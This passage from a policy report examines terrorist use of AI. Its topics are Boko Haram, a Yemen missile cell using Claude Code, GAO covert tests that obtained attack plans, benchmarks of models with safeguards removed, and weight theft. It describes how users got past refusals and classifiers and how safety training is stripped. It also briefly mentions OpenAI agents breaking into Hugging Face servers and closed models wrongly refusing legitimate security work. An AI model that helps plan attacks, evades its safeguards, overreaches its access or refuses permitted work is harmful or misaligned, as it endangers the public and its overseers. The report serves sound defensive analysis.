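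The training suggests that Boko Haram spread AI skills the way armed groups have long spread knowledge of bombs and drones. It also shows that a group can keep such a skill when one member dies or leaves. However, using these tools is very different from possessing the AI systems behind them. Every tool HSToday lists is available to the public, and the factions reportedly paid for subscriptions like any other customer.

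Three things make these accounts more credible. Juelich spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice contradictions. Members of two rival factions, trained by different contacts, told broadly similar stories. Some of the details, such as the rules about who could ask a question, are also mundane enough to be convincing.

People who have left an armed group may misremember, exaggerate its abilities or tell a researcher what they think she wants to hear. Those who leave and agree to talk may also differ from those who stay. Former members may not know why an attack succeeded. A commander who has lost 60 of 200 men would probably send fewer next time even without a chatbot's advice. Foreign trainers arrived at about the same time as the AI and could have improved the group's tactics. A former member told Juelich, as quoted in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist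 groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, "We believe it knows everything." People who believe that will probably give AI too much credit. Chat records from the group's laptops would be much better evidence of what it asked and what the AI answered.

Sources also disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says most took place in 2023 and 2024. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, says she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026, and her dates are more likely to be right. The period the interviewees described matters more. According to ASIS International, most of the use dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups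 in 2024, so what they said about training in 2025 may be second-hand.

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and HSToday reports that she does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. But ASIS International quotes her report as saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, that no single improvement could have made possible. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the second describes what combined improvements could do in principle. The interviews support the weaker claim that members found AI useful and believed it made them more effective.

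### Gradual change or a sharp break

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It argues that most of the information is already online and that AI mainly organises it faster. Violence also remains difficult because attackers panic, make mistakes and fail to get what they need, and AI advice does little to solve these problems. A complex attack also requires money, trust and experience. Police can use AI too, to search financial records and sort through huge numbers of posts. CSIS therefore predicts a modest increase in the competence of low-level attackers.

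Sceptics also worry about the harm done by overestimating the threat. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the British case for invading Iraq in 2003. Time and money spent on an imagined AI attack can't be used to stop simpler ones, such as someone driving a van into a crowd. Still, a false alarm in 2003 is weak evidence about a different technology today, and a government can prepare for an unlikely attack without going to war.

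Much of the disagreement between CSIS and Juelich is only apparent. CSIS mostly discusses inexperienced individuals and terrorism in general, while Juelich studied Boko Haram, an insurgency that already had thousands of fighters. CSIS says that small improvements matter where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, which describes Boko Haram well. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS brief, also wrote the editor's note to Juelich's article, in which he says that Boko Haram has used AI to make itself more deadly. He evidently sees no contradiction, and there is little, because a group can become more deadly without fighting in a new way.

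Older assessments may also have been right at the time. In July 2024 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, a British research centre, called terrorists' efforts with generative AI "predominantly low-stakes, low-impact". Researchers could then see mostly what terrorists posted online. A group wants people to see its propaganda, but it has no reason to post the questions it asks AI about captured weapons.

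Sources disagree about whether jihadists use AI much at all. In an unpublished working paper from 2026, Thomas Hegghammer, a leading scholar of jihadism, wrote that they do not appear to be using generative AI at present because they have no operational need for it. If Juelich's interviewees are even roughly right, Boko Haram does use it. Hegghammer could still be right about most jihadist groups, although the Islamic State seems to have trained ISWAP and could have trained its other affiliates. ASIS International quotes Juelich's report as saying that it probably has. That is an inference, and nobody has yet published comparable interviews with former members of those affiliates.

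Juelich also goes further than CSIS, arguing that small gains can add up to new capabilities. Former members told her that AI had been important in learning to weaponise drones. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which carries part of her article, quotes a former commander's explanation: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Juelich suggests that this might also explain why a weapons cell in Yemen turned to an AI coding tool. If the commander is right, AI supplies some of the practical knowledge that Aum lacked. Modern Ghana reports that Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, thinks Juelich's findings fit his own. His view is closer to CSIS's, though, because he thinks AI is more likely to make groups better at what they already do than to lead to new types of attack.

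None of this shows that a sharp break has happened. Juelich says the known cases fall short of the mass-casualty attacks that some AI safety experts, the heads of AI companies and the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warn about. Predictions of a break are about future systems, and the history of terrorist technology is an imperfect guide to those. Drones and chatbots made terrorist groups' existing members more effective, whereas AGI could do the work of specialists the groups never had. The shortage of specialists partly explains the caution that CSIS describes. Juelich cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that models could already do some military and intelligence tasks that once required scarce, highly trained experts.

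I think the evidence favors the gradual view for the commercial tools that terrorists have used so far. That view is much less secure as a forecast, because Aum and the Islamic State both had to rely on human experts who could make mistakes, run out of time or be killed. Broekaert and Clarke take a sensible middle position. They argue that AI makes the worst cases considerably worse but only moderately raises the severity of likelier ones, such as propaganda and help with planning, though even small gains in efficiency can compound over time.

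## Using commercial AI services through ordinary accounts

Opening an account with a commercial AI service is the easiest way for terrorists to use a frontier model, and it gives them the least control. They need only a phone or laptop and perhaps a bank card, but the provider can refuse them service or cut them off. Boko Haram's AI teams had this kind of access, if Juelich's interviewees are right.

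### What a provider can see and do

A provider can check who its users are and where they are, but determined users get around these checks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, including China and Russia. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes users in both countries who disguised their location. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic could not tell from the account who was using Claude. In another case, a suspected affiliate of the cybercrime group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, a credential that lets software use a model with the usage billed to the key's owner, and used it for about three weeks.

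The model can also refuse requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent on the rest of the developer's work. Providers therefore add filters called classifiers, which can block an exchange even when the model would have answered.

Classifiers let a provider restrict the most dangerous functions and leave the rest of the service open. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting a lethal bird flu virus to mammals. Because classifiers blocked this subject on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher had to use two of its weakest, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant any harm. The company put still tighter limits on biology in Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models.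 The only misuse Anthropic described that involved its Fable or Mythos models was a case of distillation. That is encouraging, although these models are newer and people have had less time to misuse them.

Some misuse only becomes visible across many conversations. A student might ask one question about control software, but a hundred such questions from one account may reveal a missile programme. Anthropic used automated checks and its own investigators to find and ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed. Some business services keep no record of what their customers type, which leaves investigators much less to review.

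A ban may not last long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in excluded countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days.

### The weapons cell in northern Yemen

Anthropic's clearest example of what may be an armed group using its models is a cell in northern Yemen. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and another set of missiles that included a hypersonic design.

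Anthropic named no group. The Houthis are the obvious suspects. They are an Iranian-backed armed movement that controls most of northern Yemen and has fired long-range missiles at Israel. Three missile programmes could hardly run on Houthi territory without the movement's consent. But this inference rests on location, and the engineers could have been members, contractors or foreigners. If they did work for the Houthis, insurgents who hold territory have used a frontier model to develop weapons.

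The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to help write the software that steers and steadies a missile in flight. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's code. In effect, the cell had a small software team without having to recruit engineers, pay them or trust them with its secrets. However, using Claude revealed those secrets to an American company.

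Claude filled a gap in a team that could already build rockets. Anthropic says the users in its four weapons-development cases, including this one, already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. A lone attacker with the same account would have had guidance software but still lacked a missile.

Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them. It doesn't give a number, but a number might not help much, because the effect depends on which requests the model answered, not just how many.

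The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) says the cell tried unsuccessfully to build missiles, which goes slightly further than the evidence. Anthropic could see how the cell used Claude but had only a limited view of the wider programme. First launches often fail, sometimes for reasons unrelated to software, and engineers learn from the failures.

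Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then, the cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit, which let it test designs on a computer without Claude or commercial engineering software. Anthropic says that banning every account it could link to the users in such cases "shut down the whole operation", but that can only be true of their use of Claude. The cell still had its toolkit, and presumably the code it had saved and whatever its members had learned.

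The ban may still have hurt the cell, because people who relied on Claude to write their software may struggle to fix it when it breaks, much as the Islamic State's car bombs got worse after its engineers died. But the cell could switch to another company's model or download one.

It's hard to say how much Claude added. If the Houthis were behind the cell, they already had long-range missiles and Iranian help with them, so the main gain may have been less dependence on Iran. The account also comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it against the conversations. The company has an interest in looking vigilant, but it also made the unflattering admission that its product helped design missiles for weeks or months before anyone stopped it.

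### The GAO's covert tests

The Yemen cell was a skilled team working on a long project. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, published a study of what someone posing as an ordinary user could get in less than a day.

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO for the study. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most widely used American services. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each service once in spring 2026. The models were Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series, according to Homeland Security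 News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which service produced which plan.

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* reports that all four services tested resisted at some point but eventually provided information that could help an attacker, each in less than 12 hours. Two produced plans for vehicle bombs, one for a drone attack on the power grid, and one for a firearms attack on the grid. Investigators visited sites and consulted experts to check the plans. In an interview for Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the explosives would detonate.

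The plans contained mistakes. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that one map misplaced roads and another plan overlooked high walls around the target. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) adds that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Walsh told Cybernews that the bomb plans were "free of hallucinations", but only those plans gave exact dates, so the wrong date must have come from one of them. He may have meant only the instructions for the device.

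#### How the companies replied

All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses using its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which it said generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. No outsider has checked these claims. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged three of the original responses to have fallen short of its policies and said the new model refused the prompts behind them. If OpenAI is right, about 1% of the responses fell short, and GAO still obtained the help it sought. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a persistent user will fail.

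OpenAI also complained that GAO had not always separated what ChatGPT contributed from what investigators added. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content, but said it could not verify the findings. It also pointed out that GAO had no baseline without AI, so it could not measure uplift. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones, and that it moderates accounts according to risk. The results may therefore apply more to attackers living in the United States than to fighters abroad.

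MeriTalk reports that GAO accepted some of the criticism, agreeing with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not show which service was safest.

#### What the tests show about real attackers

The tests are good evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 could not reliably stop a determined user, but much weaker evidence that AI makes an attack more likely to succeed. GAO says that the information was not new and that the services helped by turning it into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. However, GAO did not measure how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. IBTimes UK reports that when Anthropic raised this, GAO said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

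Investigators also combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience. A professional investigator knows what a workable plan looks like and can spot a bad answer that a novice may build on. But real attackers can spend far longer than 12 hours, and an organisation can train people to use the tools.

An investigator also has no reason to fear being caught, but a plotter who keeps getting refused may reasonably wonder whether someone is reading the conversation. Some will give up. Those who continue still face the practical difficulties of an attack. Walsh told Cybernews that AI can't go to the store for you, though he expects agents to take over more of the work.

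According to authorities cited by ABC News, gunmen in Florida and Canada used commercial AI services to plan mass shootings. They may not have needed this help, since people planned mass shootings long before chatbots existed.

### Control on loan

A terrorist with an account does not control the model, but he keeps whatever it has already produced for him, even if the provider bans him.

The value of this kind of control therefore depends on how long an attacker needs it. Someone who wants a plan for one attack may need the model for only an afternoon. In the GAO tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, by which time a real attacker would have had his plan.

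The Yemen cell needed help for longer, and losing its accounts probably slowed it down. A group that wanted an AI to run its daily operations, or an AGI to serve as a permanent staff of engineers and planners, would be in a much worse position, because a company in California could cut off its access at any time. It could open new accounts, but each one would give the provider another chance to find it.

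### Does monitoring expose plots?

Counter-terrorism officials should arguably be glad when terrorists use commercial AI, because a plotter who asks a chatbot for help gives a written record of his plans to a company that can read it and tell the police. He would leave no such record if he used a library or a downloaded model. Anthropic notes that in the past, governments, UN panels and outside investigators uncovered secret weapons work by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. But it learned of three missile programmes in Yemen from the engineers' own requests.

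The argument is right about some plotters, especially inexperienced ones who say openly what they want. With a lone attacker, a chatbot conversation may be the only warning anyone gets. More careful users are harder to spot. Anthropic says that people seeking to misuse AI for biological harm are often unsophisticated if they are openly malicious, and that more sophisticated users make their requests look legitimate. Walsh told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

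The number of users makes the problem worse. Suppose a service has 500 million users, ten of whom are planning attacks, and its automated checks flag all ten but also one in every 100,000 innocent users. Investigators would have to rule out about 5,000 innocent people quickly to find the ten, then decide which cases to report. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that it had banned the attacker's account the previous year and considered telling the police, but had decided that the threat did not seem imminent enough.

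Even when monitoring works, the plotter may get a lot of help first. Discovering the Yemen cell provided valuable intelligence, but the cell still came away with a simulation toolkit. A provider could keep watching a user instead of banning them straight away, as police often do with suspects. When the banned virology platform came back, Anthropic learned more about what its customers were doing. But a company that knowingly let a missile team carry on would be helping to build the missile, and the company shouldn't make that decision alone.

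This does not justify weakening safeguards to keep terrorists using a service. A refused request can leave just as good a record as an answered one, without helping the plotter. The main drawback of refusing is that he may switch to another model. The operator of the virology platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and a Chinese weapons researcher ran a model on his own network alongside Claude. Monitoring is therefore most useful while commercial models are clearly better than the ones people can run themselves.

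## Downloading open-weight models

A group that downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely and does not have to steal it. No company can cut off the group's access by closing an account, and once the model runs on the group's own machines, nobody else can read the questions or the answers. A user with some technical skill can also remove the model's safety training and share the altered copy with people who lack that skill.

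*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) stresses that publishing the weights is irreversible. No government could switch off a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, but a closed model can be withdrawn quickly. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

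In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects violent groups to find open models very attractive because they are free and some run on fairly simple devices. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorists and cartels, and now helps run a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, an interest he discloses. Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, goes further in *Guardrails Under Test*. He argues that a frontier model without its safety training, running on private hardware, would be close to an ideal terrorist technology because it would be cheap, simple to use and hard to detect. Cronin and others say terrorists look for much the same qualities.

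Few models, if any, have all of these qualities. The ones that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best, and Hadley accepts that nobody could run a model with 2.8 trillion weights at home. He worries that somebody with the means will offer such a model as an online service from a country with permissive laws. Terrorists would then not need their own hardware, but they would again depend on an operator who could read their conversations and whose servers the police might seize.

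There is little evidence that terrorists have taken this route. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, killing more than 70 people in total. One was a car bombing in New Delhi in November 2025 that killed at least a dozen people. The plotters' engineer had researched the device with ChatGPT and YouTube, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), but he might have managed with YouTube alone.

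LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* describes the clearest case involving an altered open model. A self-described Nazi took a model without safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a price that refers to two neo-Nazi slogans. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that, apart from that chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models it tested. But outsiders would miss private use. Anthropic discovered the missile cell in Yemen because the cell used its service. If the cell had used a downloaded model, investigators would probably have had to wait for a defector or a captured laptop.

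### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism published its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026 to measure how far AI models comply with requests for help with terrorism. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that the pilot produced 2,339 graded outputs across 26 kinds of misuse. Tech Against Terrorism funded the work itself and took no money from the companies whose models it tested.

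The testers sent each request once, in English, and did not try again after a refusal. They worded each request in three ways, giving a harmful purpose, no particular purpose or an innocent one.

To judge uplift, they used an agent to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. They then graded how much the model's answer added to that. This comparison is better than most because it addresses the usual objection that everything was already online. It also gives the benchmark a baseline without the chatbot, which the GAO tests lacked.

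About a third of the responses gave usable help that a search would not turn up. The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content, so anyone who judged the responses by their opening words would have thought these models much safer than they were. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) adds that the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of requests about some less obvious subjects, which suggests that developers trained them to refuse the questions they expected.

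Two of the 27 models were altered copies from which outsiders had removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which raised the averages for the whole group. Across all the models, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user gave an innocent one. If the averages weight every model equally, and the altered pair complied at the same rate whatever the stated purpose, the other 25 models complied with about 11% of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 38% when it was innocent. The stated purpose still had a large effect, but ordinary models were rather more resistant to an openly declared terrorist than the 17% average would indicate.

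In the pilot, whether a model was open or closed made little difference as long as it kept its safety training. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. But the pilot had only four closed models, too few to support a general comparison.

#### The larger test in October

Tech Against Terrorism published a second edition in October 2026. It tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them, using a little over 200 requests, each put in three ways, for a total of 627. Of the ranked models, 81 failed and only two passed outright, both made by Anthropic. A model failed if it gave one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, so a model that refused 626 requests could still fail. That standard is reasonable if one answer is enough for an attacker, but it makes the 81 failures sound worse than they are. The National's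 *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that models gave usable responses to a declared terrorist slightly less than 2% of the time.

All 13 models without safety training failed. Newsbeast's *Τρομακτικά ευρήματα για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* gives their response rates as 87% to 92%, close to the pilot's result. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before it was altered and about 3 afterwards. However, Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the score measures only how readily a model answers, so an altered copy may still get the chemistry wrong.

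Infobae's *Un informe revela que solo 2 de 134 modelos de IA superaron* (2026) reports that an altered version of a new model now takes less than three days on average to appear online, compared with more than 24 days in 2024. A developer who discovers a problem a week after publishing a model is therefore probably too late to prevent altered copies from appearing.

#### What single questions can measure

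Hadley calls every figure in the pilot a lower bound, because a real user would rephrase the request and try again. He is right about the answers models will give, since GAO's investigators got something useful from all four commercial services they tested when they kept trying for several hours.

But it isn't a lower bound on how much the models would help a terrorist succeed. According to CBS News, the second edition tests only whether a model supplies the requested information, not whether anyone could use it. A novice could misread an accurate answer or fail to get the materials. Outsiders also can't easily check the grading, because Tech Against Terrorism had to remove the dangerous details from the published report.

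Asking again would make little difference with models that have no safety training, since they already answer nearly everything. Their usefulness is limited by how much they know and how well they reason, so the main question about this route is how good the best open models are.

### The distance to the frontier

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones mostly come from comparing test scores. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the lag is between six months and a year.

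Some open models have caught up faster. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, then about four months old, on many well-known reasoning tests. But developers choose which results to advertise, and a model can match another at mathematics and still be much worse at long tasks.

The gap also varies by skill. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Judging by that test, a terrorist who wanted help with biology would have gained very little by stealing the closed model instead of downloading the open one.

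Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models. Moonshot says that it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested K3 on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5, as Hadley reports. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Moonshot published the weights four days after the two bodies reported their results.

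### Waiting instead of stealing

If an open model will soon match the best closed one, a group can wait for it. If open models trail closed ones by L months, a group that steals a closed model on its release day gets it about L months before a group that waits for an open equivalent.

The lead is usually shorter than that. Let s be the number of months between the model's release and the theft, and d any extra delay in getting the stolen copy to work. Then:

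lead = L − s − d

If the lag L is six months, the theft happens two months after release (s is two months) and installation takes an extra month, the thief is three months ahead. If only the lag changes, he is one month ahead with a lag of four months and nine months ahead with a lag of a year. If he steals the model before its release, s is negative and he could be ahead by more than L.

A thief would have this advantage only temporarily, because the stolen model stays the same while developers keep releasing better open-weight ones. After roughly L months a free model would match it, and soon afterwards free models would be better. Stealing a frontier model therefore makes little sense for a group that can wait, especially since a theft would lead several governments to search for the group.

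The same arithmetic limits what security at AI companies can achieve. Even perfect protection of one developer's weights delays a patient group by only about L months if someone else publishes an equivalent model.

However, a few months may matter a great deal to some groups. Aum Shinrikyo released its sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid. A copy stolen early may also be more useful than the same model six months later, because by then defenders will have used comparable models to find and fix weaknesses.

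The argument fails if open models stop keeping up with closed ones. Companies that publish weights still have to recover the cost of training, and if they run out of money, change their business or come under pressure from their governments, L could grow to several years. A group that had planned to wait would then have a much stronger reason to steal a closed model.

The most dangerous models may also stay closed even if L remains short on average. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model to the general public at first because of what it could do in cyberattacks. If every developer that reached a similar level made the same choice, a group might never be able to download that capability, even as open-weight models kept improving at everything else. But if even one developer published such a model, the group could download it.

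Faster progress would also make each month of lag matter more. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested the company was making about two years' worth of progress in a year. At that rate, a model six months behind would be as far behind as a model a year behind used to be. If the first AGI speeds up research further, even a short wait for a free equivalent could leave someone very far behind. The argument from waiting is therefore weaker for AGI than for today's models, and AGI is usually what people have in mind when they worry about terrorists stealing an AI system.

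### Working out who might misuse a model

Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe to publish, and the answer depends on who might get it. A model that adds nothing for a state laboratory could help a lone attacker a great deal, while one that writes excellent missile software is no use to a man without a rocket. Zhang, whose paper was a master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about such people vague. He proposes that they describe the adversary before they test the model, using six attributes:

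- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the relevant field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time horizon

The evaluators would then design a test to match the profile. If they are worried about an amateur with a month to spare, they should test what amateurs can do with the model in a month, because they would learn little from a biologist's score. Writing the profile down first also makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a worrying result afterwards on the grounds that the attacker was unrealistic. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers register before a trial.

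Zhang designed the profiles for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they would work for other kinds of terrorism too. They would distinguish between lone attackers, underground cells and movements that hold territory, whose resources differ so much that one test could hardly cover all three.

A single attacker profile cannot describe people who share the work. The man who sold the neo-Nazi chatbot supplied the technical skill, and his customers needed only $14.88. A developer must therefore assume that the most skilled person with a motive will remove the safety training and that the least skilled will use the modified model. The profile also has to cover future attackers, since the weights will still be available years later, when computers are cheaper and other tools are better.

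Profiling the attacker also doesn't remove the doubt about whether tests can prove a model safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Even a developer that profiled the attacker perfectly could fail to test a question that its model should refuse.

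### The dispute over remedies

Hadley wants every developer to try to remove its own model's safeguards before publishing the weights, and to disclose the results. If removal proves easy and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. He knows of no major open-weight release for which the developer has published such a test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar system with several tiers, in which a developer could share a model more widely if it had stronger evidence that the model was safe. Krueger's objection applies to both proposals. If tests can't show that a model is safe, a strict regulator might never approve a release, and a lenient one might approve models because nobody had yet found the problem.

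The US government has taken a much lighter approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies until 1 August to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. It also told them to develop a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities and to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Hadley objects that nobody plans to test systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Developers do some of this testing themselves. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both mention extremism in the safety documents for recent models, but neither defines the term there.

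A voluntary American framework leaves a gap because many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Testing alone does little to close it. For example, two governments tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot still ran it as a service and found weak safeguards, but they had no authority to stop the company from publishing the weights.

#### Hosting services

If governments can't stop publication, they could try to make altered copies harder to find. The National reports that Tech Against Terrorism wants companies that host or list models to exclude copies that fail an independent test from search results, recommendations and app stores, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants such a copy. In September 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

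Hugging Face says it already moderates what people upload. Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning and society, told CBS News that some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research and might make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also said that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful, because refusals block legitimate work too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models to investigate because advanced closed models wrongly classified its work as an attack and refused to help.

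The example is good evidence for keeping capable open models available, but much weaker evidence for hosting altered copies without restrictions, because CBS News describes the models only as open-weight. But NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that police may use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks. A programmer who makes software for altering models told NPR that he objects to a few large companies deciding what an AI may discuss.

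Restrictions on hosting would mostly affect casual users. Fishman proposes that hosting companies employ analysts to look for abuse, but he expects that this would create friction without stopping a group from running a model on its own machines.

Companies that rent out computers for inference may be better placed. Hadley suggests that they check customers who run altered models at scale. These checks would target the largest models, which have the most to offer a terrorist and need expensive hardware that most violent groups would have to rent, but would miss small models.

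#### Export controls

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks from open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The June directive to Anthropic worked because one American company ran the models and could switch them off. No company can do that once a model's weights are public, and an American ban on publishing weights would not bind a developer in Beijing. Such a ban could also leave people who want open models dependent on Chinese ones.

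#### The case for openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that publishing them makes advanced AI more accessible, increases transparency and lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argued that attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

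Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder, according to CBS News. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them.

Tech Against Terrorism doesn't want to ban open models either. Hadley values them for their cost and privacy, and because they let countries without a frontier laboratory run capable AI under their own laws. He proposes that a developer withhold a particular model if it is highly capable and its safeguards are easy to remove. The letter's case against prohibition doesn't address this narrower proposal.

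The companies' argument about defence also applies mainly to software. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to protect everything, and that early polling of experts suggests AI may favour attackers in the short term. Still, a defender with a good model can find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. An open model seems much less likely to help protect a crowd from a car bomb.

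## Stealing the weights of a closed model

A violent group that can't wait for an open-weight equivalent, or that wants a model nobody plans to publish, would have to steal a closed model's weights. Possessing them would give it the third level of control. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of such thefts by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, says that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) to abuse the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

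A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes longer and is easier to notice than copying a list of passwords. But the developer can't keep them on a computer with no outside connection, because customers expect a commercial model to answer at any hour.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, about how somebody might get the weights and who could manage it. It listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

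- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual forms of access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which means working through people

Attackers had already used the great majority of these methods against real targets.

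RAND also sorted attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the same scale.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
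| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
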